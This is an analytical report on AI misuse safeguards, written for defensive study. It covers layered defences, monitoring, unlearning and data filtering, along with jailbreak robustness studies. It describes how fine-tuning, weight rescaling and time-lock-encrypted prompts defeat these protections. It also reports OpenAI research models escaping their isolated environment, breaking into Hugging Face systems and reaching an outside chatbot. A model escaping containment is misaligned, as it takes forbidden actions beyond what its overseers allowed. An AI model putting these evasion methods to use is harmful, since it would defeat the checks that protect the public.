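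Greenblatt's separate, monitored service for biology uses the same idea. In effect, the developer disables the capability for most people and uses detection for the rest, which leaves fewer exchanges to monitor. Suppose the company's reviewers can read one in 1,000 of all exchanges. If the biology service handles 1 per cent of the exchanges and the reviewers read only those, they can read one in ten of them.

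The arrangement suits biology better than cybersecurity. Most people never need advanced virology, but many programmers need to understand how software fails, so a large share of customers might end up using the specialist model. The developer also has to protect the specialist model's weights from theft.

### How layers multiply

Even a well-designed system of access will let some attackers through, which is the main reason for adding other safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, describes a strategy called defence in depth and illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the next slice will often stop what gets through. The slices represent safeguards in training, safeguards in the deployed product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm.

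The chance that a harmful request gets past two safeguards, A and B, is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If the safeguards fail independently, the last term is B's ordinary miss rate. Two safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests would then together miss 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.10), or ten in 1,000. A third independent safeguard with the same miss rate would reduce that to one in 1,000.

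Safeguards rarely fail independently, because the same skilled people tend to defeat all of them. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests come from careless users and 100 from someone with a good jailbreak. Each safeguard misses 2 per cent of the careless requests and 82 per cent of the skilled ones. That makes 18 + 82 = 100 misses, so each still has a miss rate of 10 per cent. But the number of requests that get past both is

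900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 0.4 + 67.2 = 67.6

Almost seven times as many requests get through as the simple multiplication predicts, even though the safeguards are independent within each group. Nearly all the requests that get through come from the skilled attacker.

Greenblatt recognised that a user who could consistently get past the model and all its monitors would defeat his plan, so he wanted the monitors to be varied. A commenter suggested sending the stronger monitor a random sample of the exchanges that the weaker one had passed, as well as those it flagged as suspicious. This would occasionally catch something the weaker monitor had missed and help the developer estimate how often it misses things.

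Safeguards that depend on different things should fail together less often. A cleverly worded prompt can't produce a biosafety certificate or draw out knowledge the model never had. But one event can still defeat several safeguards at once. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without identity checks, classifiers or account bans. In *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information defeated the combination of filtering and circuit breakers. Multiplying separately measured miss rates therefore underestimates how often the combined system will fail, so developers need to have skilled people attack the whole system.

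### What developers do

Developers already use several layers of safeguards. GovAI's survey *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan et al., August 2026) covers five practices at leading AI companies. Two of them, filtering the pretraining text and applying techniques after pretraining, change the model itself. Monitoring and access control operate around the deployed model. The fifth, evaluation before release, informs the developer's decisions about release conditions and safeguards but doesn't block anyone itself.

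The Frontier Model Forum also lists filtering and unlearning among common safeguards, and says that companies building products on someone else's model may want to use classifiers and monitor their own users. This matters for open-weight models because a company that runs one as a hosted service can monitor its customers even though the original developer can't.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of the company's four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The emphasis on each layer changes as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the company relies mainly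 on isolation and monitoring during research. Employees who use a model before release get the same classifiers against biological and cyber misuse as the public.

After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users who misuse the model. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which should help them catch someone who spreads a project across accounts so that none looks suspicious. OpenAI also restricts some of its strongest capabilities to vetted users, through Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that outsiders test the most capable models and their protections against misuse, and that OpenAI has withheld some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they needed further work to reach its safety standards.

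Two incidents involving OpenAI's models show the value of a second layer of protection, although neither was misuse by a customer. In July 2026, models in an internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models. In September, another research model found a gap in its isolation and reached an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that this time monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the model kept working for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent points.

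None of OpenAI's four layers removes dangerous knowledge. But the company has filtered training text for an open-weight model, so its practice broadly fits the view that the defence should depend on who holds the weights. It is harder to judge whether its layers work well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how effective safeguards are in varied real-world use, and says developers differ widely in how much they disclose about them.

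### Where the next hour of work should go

Critics can fairly object that "use every layer" doesn't answer the original question. Developers have limited money and expert time, and each safeguard burdens honest users, so they still have to decide which one to improve. And if a company needs excellent monitoring anyway, a filter may add little protection.

Defenders can reply that layering makes the question easier to answer. If two safeguards fail independently, halving either one's miss rate halves the number of harmful requests that get through. The developer should therefore choose the improvement with the smaller total burden, counting both its expense and its effect on honest users. On a hosted model this will often mean improving a classifier, since retraining one costs far less than repeating pretraining.

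When failures are correlated, the developer should work on the attacks that defeat both safeguards. In the example above, making one safeguard perfect against careless users would stop less than one extra request in 1,000, because the other already catches nearly all of them. Halving one safeguard's miss rate against the skilled attacker would stop about 34. A filter could be worth adding here even if it removed only part of the knowledge, provided that the attacks that evade the monitors couldn't recover what it removed.

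The developer of an open-weight model can only work on disabling the capability more thoroughly or decide whether to release the weights.

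## Does a removed capability come back under fine-tuning?

A model can learn most subjects with enough data, so a removal method should be judged by how much data an attacker needs to restore the capability and whether that data must be about the forbidden subject.

### Ten unrelated examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared three protections on the Zephyr-7B model, which scored 64.4 per cent on the WMDP biology questions when untreated. The first, already applied by Li and colleagues, was RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random target. The other two were NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and ordinary refusal training on the same topics. Łucki, Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned each protected model on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the tested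 knowledge.

| Protection | Score before the attack (%) | After ten unrelated examples (%) | After five examples on the forbidden subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 47.4 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

Ten examples on other subjects can't have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU was even easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was the hardest to undo, but fine-tuning on a thousand unrelated examples fully restored the score under all three protections.

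The team also read the model's answers off its intermediate layers. Their accuracy was 31.8 per cent after RMU, which is close to chance, and 48.2 per cent after refusal training. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that probes recovered almost nothing from their unlearned models. But near-chance accuracy on this test appears to be poor evidence of removal, since the same RMU model regained nearly all of the capability after fine-tuning on ten examples.

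Most of these attacks fall outside RMU's main purpose, which was to protect hosted models. One that is more worrying for a hosted model placed text in front of the question. This raised the RMU model's score to 53.9 per cent, although the team needed the weights to find that text. The regained scores overstate what an attacker would get. Some of the prompts that restored the multiple-choice score left the model unable to hold a conversation, and when it could converse, its answers were often wrong. The study covered a single model with seven billion parameters.

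### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

When an attacker trains on the forbidden subject itself, it is hard to tell recovery from fresh learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated the two with the test that Xiao and colleagues later used: retrain the model on four fifths of the removed facts and ask about the rest. They measured

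recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

If the original model scores 80 per cent and the unlearned one scores 72, the recovery rate is 90 per cent. The questions had four options, so a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still score about 25 per cent by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31 per cent.

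Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They removed three kinds of knowledge that the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each time, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. For RMU and two other methods, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep by no more than 5 per cent. Even when they applied RMU to the dates so forcefully that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought most of the dates back.

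The researchers got a different result when they taught the model random birthdays for made-up people, removed that information and ran the same test. Recovery was below 35 per cent for two of the three methods, close to what guessing would give, but stayed high for RMU. Facts recently learned in fine-tuning are apparently easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so tests on invented facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

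The birthdays also served as a check on the test. A model that had not seen them before was trained on four fifths of them and scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, so learning some birthdays helps very little in guessing the others.

A low recovery rate would not prove that the information is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills, because the parts of a skill aren't independent. In the case of the COBOL ban, a model that relearned four fifths of the language could work out much of the rest.

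### How the evaluation changes the result

RepNoise and TAR were supposed to do better, because their designers planned for an attacker who retrains the model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google, re-examined both. It tested the models that the designers had released, mostly with the kinds of attack that the designers had claimed their methods could resist.

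The released TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. According to the original paper, two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original code, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the training examples. The best run of every attack exceeded 60 per cent, close to the model's score before TAR. The original figures fell within the range of the five runs, but an attacker can keep the best run. If each run has a one in five chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵).

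The original RepNoise tests had no randomness because the code never shuffled the training examples. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each of three settings five times. At two of the settings, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one. Deeb and Roger had also broken RepNoise by searching widely over training settings.

Other small changes mattered too:

- Widely used training software made the attacks on both defences more reliable than the designers' own software did.
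- TAR seems to work partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. With settings that kept those steps steady, the attack largely succeeded every time.
- The first released version of TAR scored above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning when the team put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

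Both defences also failed under fine-tuning on harmless data, as RMU had. Training on a hundred harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and training on the retain set largely restored the TAR model's biology score.

Qi and colleagues compare evaluating safeguards to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They recommend that claims about safeguards specify the attacks they cover just as precisely. They also object to averaging results over attacks, as the TAR paper did with 28 of them, because an attacker needs only one that works.

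Their results are also a reason for caution about the newer unlearning methods. Xiao and colleagues found that relearning raised a biology score only to 26.4 per cent, but they were testing a defence they had designed themselves. The result may well hold up, but RepNoise and TAR also looked durable until other people attacked them.

### Defeating the safeguard without training

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two well-known attacks that need little compute and no further training. It tries them on TAR and on SEAM, a newer defence that arranges a model's weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered without an attack and under the most effective combination.

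| Set of harmful requests | Refusal training only (%) | With SEAM (%) | With TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 86 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 28 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 99 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 98 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection because the attacker never triggered its trap. TAR gave much more, though perhaps less than it appears from the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuo and colleagues report that one of the same attacks succeeded against TAR 77 per cent of the time on HarmBench.

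These rates tend to overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 attack variants worked. Still, ten variants chosen beforehand achieved 85 per cent of the full rate on average. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, which doesn't establish that the answer was correct.

Kuo and colleagues' results show that resistance to fine-tuning offers little protection on its own if the knowledge is still in the model and there is another way to reach it. They don't show that unlearned facts come back without training, because the researchers used both defences to make refusals persist, not to remove knowledge.

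### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Filtering ought to be harder to undo. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model until its refusal rate was close to zero, then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser.

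The attacked model scored slightly higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the others. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this attack had not brought the model to "High" capability, the level at which it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but not the decision to release the weights.

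This study tested the finished model and only incidentally the filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training text and had also cut several general biology datasets by about half. To measure the cut's effect, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut, and compared them. The two did about equally well on general tests, and gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general scores would predict, so halving the biology datasets had no clear effect. The comparison provides little evidence about the filter itself, and the study had no unfiltered copy of gpt-oss to attack alongside the filtered one.

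The researchers suggest that an attacker may also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since twice as much hadn't helped o4-mini. If so, this training would restore little capability because the model had little to regain.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Developers also filter the training data of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2 predicts DNA sequences, and its training data excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter version could make up for the missing data.

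They first trained the model on all but one species in a genus (a group of closely related species), then tested how well it predicted sequences from the one left out. Within 50 steps, it predicted them about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. This took 0.72 hours on one high-end processor, or about $3 at the $4 an hour a later study uses. The results were much weaker when the researchers left out a whole genus and trained on related ones. In one family of viruses, a thousand steps reduced a measure of the model's prediction error by about 20 per cent, but the model still did worse than on harmless sequences. In another family, two thousand steps made no significant difference.

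The next test measured how well the model could rank mutations by their effect on a virus. After 28.9 processor-hours of fine-tuning, or roughly $115, the correlation between its rankings and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model trained without a filter. But a simple probe trained on the original Evo 2's internal activity and some laboratory measurements reached 0.159 with no fine-tuning, so the filter seems to have left much of this ability in place.

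A correlation of 0.16 is low, and Wei and colleagues say that the model's abilities are still too limited for malicious users to exploit readily. They also had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much capability the filter had removed or when fine-tuning had fully restored it.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). The group, which included researchers from Oxford, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size they trained one model on all the data and another on the data without viral proteins and their close relatives. They counted a filtered model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

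The filter worked better on larger models. As unfiltered models grew, they got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. A slightly narrower filter, which removed only the viral proteins themselves, prevented about two thirds of that improvement and almost none of the improvement on other proteins. Recovering the removed capability also cost more in larger models. The dollar figures below are the paper's computing estimates, converted at the paper's own rate.

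| Parameters | Cost to recover prediction of viral proteins | Cost to recover prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The costs of predicting viral proteins are for the slowest group to recover, mostly viruses that infect bacteria. The 650-million-parameter model had caught up on most human viruses by the first check, at a cost of $2 or less.

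Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they had so much more to regain that they needed more fine-tuning to recover. All the models still recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. The rise in the cost of recovery from cents to $80 matters only if it continues through much larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison between model sizes. They tested only one design and one kind of attack, and attacks that need fewer resources may exist. They measured how well the models predict viral proteins, which is quite different from designing a dangerous virus.

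They also estimate that one of the longer fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for someone who already had the text. They describe this as enough to reverse the safeguard, but that overstates the attack's effect, since the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps.

### Why removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) that a model with no information about a subject is not necessarily slow to learn it. The case for removal depends on the assumption that it must be. Domenic Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise, which was meant to remove this kind of information.

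Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is X itself. The model outputs a·X, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0, so it contains no information about the correct answer (in the theorem's terms, the mutual information between the two is zero).

An attacker now fine-tunes the model. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer:

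L = ½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The X drops out because X² is always 1. The gradient is a − 1, which is −1 at release. Training subtracts the gradient times a step size, so with a step size of 1 the new weight is

a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The output is now X, the loss is zero, and the attacker has finished after a single step.

A guarantee of the form "any model with this much information about the subject needs at least B steps to recover" would be useless for models with zero information, where it should be strongest. The one-weight model has zero information and needs one step, so B can't be more than 1 for such models.

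The model recovers so quickly because its input and structure already suit the task, and only one number is missing. A language model that knows twenty programming languages but has never read COBOL may be in a similar, though less extreme, position. Rosati and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small language model to sort news articles. A version that had learned two categories and then had them removed took about 252 steps to relearn them. A pretrained version that had never been trained to sort the articles took about 75, and one with random weights took more than 1,000. The pretrained version was worse at the other categories, so the comparison isn't exact, but general pretraining clearly made the task much easier to learn.

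The released model's behaviour also doesn't determine whether fine-tuning will restore a capability. Suppose we add a second weight, so that the output is a·b·X. With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, but one step with a step size of 1 brings a to 1 and restores the answer. With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0, but both gradients are zero, so this kind of training never changes the weights. The two models behave identically and contain the same information about the answer, but only the first recovers.

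The same effect appears when neither weight is zero. A model with a = 0.1 and b = 1 gives the same outputs as one with a = 0.01 and b = 10, because the product ab is 0.1 in both. The gradient for a is (ab − 1)·b, which is −0.9 in the first model and −9 in the second. After one training step with a step size of 0.01, the product is about 0.109 in the first model and almost exactly 1 in the second. Rescaling the weights can therefore make recovery immediate instead of slow, even though it doesn't change the model's outputs before fine-tuning.

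Large language models also contain pairs of weights that can be rescaled in this way. A guarantee based only on information is the same for every rescaled version, so it can be no stronger than what holds for the version that relearns the capability fastest. An attacker who has the weights can choose which version to train.

### Rescaling the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues applied this to the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. Those models' resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning was the best evidence for filtering. Rosati and colleagues rescaled certain weights in the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter, which required no training or data and left the models' outputs unchanged.

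They then fine-tuned every version on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions, in 293 updates of four questions each, and kept another 100 questions for testing. They did this three times, with the training questions in a different order each time.

| Model | Final score on training questions (%) | Final score on the 100 test questions (%) | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
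| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant to fine-tuning than the filtered model, although its training data included all the biology. Slowing a model this way wouldn't work as a defence, because an attacker could scale the weights back. But the result shows that slow recovery isn't by itself evidence of missing knowledge.

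Three runs are enough to establish the slowing, because the unfiltered model as released reached 60 per cent by update 125 in every run and the slowed version never did so before update 225. The runs are weaker evidence for the speed-up, because the researchers checked the scores only every 25 updates and the original gap in speed, 125 updates against 150, is just one interval between checks.

The results were also less dramatic on the test questions than on the training questions. Rescaling narrowed the gap on the test questions from 14.7 points to 6.0 but didn't close it. With only 100 questions, a score near 55 per cent has a standard error of about five points, and running the training in a different order doesn't reduce this because the test questions stay the same. The remaining gap could therefore be real or due to chance.

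A more serious omission is that the researchers never rescaled the unfiltered model to learn faster. Their own theorem implies that a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning version of each model, and in that comparison the unfiltered model might have pulled ahead again.

The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used up to 300 million tokens of scientific papers. A single pass through about a thousand multiple-choice questions can't show whether rescaling would close the gap that remained after the longer attack. Rosati and colleagues go well beyond this evidence when they write that the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, and they accept that filtering and unlearning may still be useful. Their experiment is still a good reason for researchers studying filtering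 to test rescaled versions of each model before treating slow recovery as a barrier.

### Recovery cost with and without the data

For an attacker who already has suitable data, the measured cost of recovering a removed capability ranges from less than 15 cents for the smallest protein models to about $50 for a long attack on a filtered language model and about $115 for Evo 2's mutation rankings. These sums would not deter anyone planning a biological attack. The attacker still needs the skill to fine-tune a model, or a copy that somebody else has already retrained. Recovery may cost much more for the largest models, but no one has run these tests on a filtered model of that size.

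For an attacker without the data, filtering is harder to undo than RMU, RepNoise or TAR. Fine-tuning on harmless examples was enough to undo those three methods. Among the filtered models, fine-tuning on Wikipedia left the *Deep Ignorance* models' biology scores unchanged, and Evo 2 learned little about one genus of viruses from the others in its family. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling doesn't change this, because it made the filtered model learn faster from WMDP questions, which an attacker would still need to have.

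Even then, the protection isn't complete. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations, all in non-viral proteins. This closed 63 per cent of the gap between the filtered model and the unfiltered original on one set of viral tests, and 33 per cent on another. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed better.

The value of filtering therefore depends mostly on how hard the missing data is to get. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker can undo the filtering of a protein model for little more than the cost of computing. Practical laboratory knowledge may be much harder to assemble. Wallace and colleagues say that building some of their training sets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and they had OpenAI's resources. None of these studies measured what an outsider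 would have to spend to find and prepare such material, which may be the largest part of the cost of recovering the capability. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers and authorities may also need to control access to the dangerous data or to the models themselves.

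## Does detection hold against determined attackers and in daily use?

Attackers can disguise a harmful request so that a detector misses it. A detector can also fail because it isn't running when the request arrives. Published tests mostly measure how well detectors catch disguised requests, but leading companies have had both kinds of failure.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers out of developers' systems. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

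The institute's experts eventually broke every system, so the institute compares systems by how long that took. Davies (2025) gave some of the figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
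| The same model, other harms against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The widely repeated claim that safeguards became 40 times harder to break comes from the first row. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the change as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But the institute compared only two systems and didn't say that one developer had made both. The experts also broke the earlier system with a vulnerability that was already public, whereas they had to invent an attack on the later one. Part of the difference is therefore due to the lack of a ready-made attack on the later system, and the difference would shrink if somebody published one.

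Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". Seven hours is less than a day's work for an expert, so it wouldn't stop a well-funded group that could hire one. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, and an attacker on a live service would also risk losing accounts while experimenting.

Differences in protection between kinds of harm matter as much as the improvement over time. Developers have concentrated their extra classifiers and training on biological misuse, and a monitor built for biology may not detect misuse in other subjects. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to protect without interfering with legitimate work. Even within a protected subject, the institute found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

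In a public competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, differences in models' capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in their robustness to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The institute measured capability by each model's score on the GPQA science questions, and robustness by how often attacks on the model succeeded. It was testing an expectation that Davies says some people once held, that smarter models would see through jailbreaks without special effort from developers. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. The competition didn't measure that effort, so the claim about effort rests mainly on the institute's experience of working with developers.

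A later comparison by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, fits the same view. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions and measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards could improve without inventing anything. Until they do, an attacker who needs only one capable model can choose a poorly defended one.

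These measurements can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that its red team could now automatically produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies had already said that attackers became more sophisticated each time defenders made progress, and that a complete solution was still far off.

Results also depend on who is attacking. Commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026) noted that the institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Bounty hunters spent many hours on Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but the same result from the institute's experts after as many hours would therefore be stronger evidence of robustness.

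### A theorem about cheap filters

More investment can't remove every weakness in detection. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no prompt filter that uses little computation can work.

Their filter reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. The developer may train the filter by sending the model test prompts, but once in use, the filter can't see the model's weights, and it must let ordinary prompts through. The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there can be a model and an attacker whose prompts make that model produce harmful output, while no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell those prompts from ordinary ones.

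The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that one person can set quickly but nobody else can solve without a fixed amount of work. The version in the proof starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product n. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n

where r is a random number, t sets the difficulty, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. An outsider has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Cryptographers believe that there is no faster way without knowing p and q, and that sharing the work among many computers doesn't help. The person who set the puzzle can use a shortcut: divide 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1), keep the remainder e, and calculate r^e mod n instead.

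Suppose p is 5, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10, so n is 55. An outsider starts from 2, squares ten times modulo 55, and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The setter divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 4 × 10 = 40, keeps the remainder, 24, and finds that 2²⁴ mod 55 is also 16. With numbers this small the shortcut saves little, and anyone can see that 55 is 5 × 11. If n had hundreds of digits and t were in the billions, the outsider would need billions of squarings, but the setter would need only a few thousand multiplications.

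The attacker uses a puzzle like this to hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. In the proof, the attacker encrypts the request so that the solution to the puzzle is the key. A program that writes text normally uses random numbers to choose between possible next words, but the attacker's program uses the encrypted request instead. Encrypted messages look random, so the resulting prompt looks like any other.

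For the COBOL ban, the prompt might appear to ask for a poem about autumn but contain a hidden request for a payroll program. The model in the proof recovers the hidden message, works through the t squarings, decrypts the request and writes the program. A filter that has time for only a hundredth of those squarings can't decrypt the hidden request, so it can read only the request for a poem.

The argument depends on the filter having less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because developers want filters that need little computing. It also depends on a model built to look for hidden messages and obey them, which they concede is contrived. An ordinary model would write the poem. The theorem therefore shows that no prompt filter with less computing time than the model can guarantee safety for every model. It doesn't show that anyone can break a particular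 commercial model this way.

Real attackers can exploit a similar difference without cryptography. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a capable model and its user might communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. If a developer improves its model but not its monitor, such attacks may become easier.

### What the theorem leaves open

A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the model, and how they would make sure the filter was safe. These are good questions for a developer that distrusts its own model, but one that mainly distrusts its users could run a second copy of the model as a monitor. This might double the cost of each answer.

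Two more theorems in the paper cover prompt filters that are more powerful than the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the model has a private key and publishes the matching public key. Both apply to a model that somebody has sabotaged to help attackers, which is a much rarer problem than an ordinary jailbreak.

A detector that reads the answer may also do better. In the main theorem, the model's answer can be openly harmful, so a classifier that checks the whole exchange could stop it. The paper's separate theorem about filters on answers holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But in that theorem, the harm is hidden in the answer behind a puzzle too hard for the filter, and the outside world reveals it later. This setup fits harm that nobody can foresee from the text, such as the long-term effects of a complicated business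 plan. It fits weapons instructions less well, because the attacker has to be able to read them.

The theorems don't apply to probes, because probes read the model's internal activity. In the COBOL example, the model has to decrypt the request before it can write the program, and a probe could look for signs of COBOL at that point. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to safeguards that lack access to the model's internals.

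Reviewers can also check queries after the fact, when they have time to solve the puzzle or can just read the answer, and then close the account. A reviewer who saw only prompts would be of little use, though. Greenblatt's weak monitor caught 99.4 per cent of attackers over 100 queries because each harmful query had a 5 per cent chance of review. If harmful prompts looked exactly like ordinary ones, each would have only the 0.1 per cent chance that applies to all traffic, and the monitor would catch about 9.5 per cent of attackers.

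### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The lapse lasted from May 2025, when the company began deploying models with these classifiers, until April 2026, and was not caused by clever prompts. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

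The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and also switched off the logging that would have brought suspicious exchanges to a reviewer's attention. Only someone who went back to the raw transcripts could have discovered that the classifiers weren't working.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. The risk report acknowledges that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about, and according to a footnote, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them during this period. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. The average works out at about 2,660 exchanges per contractor, enough for the kind of long project Greenblatt had in mind.

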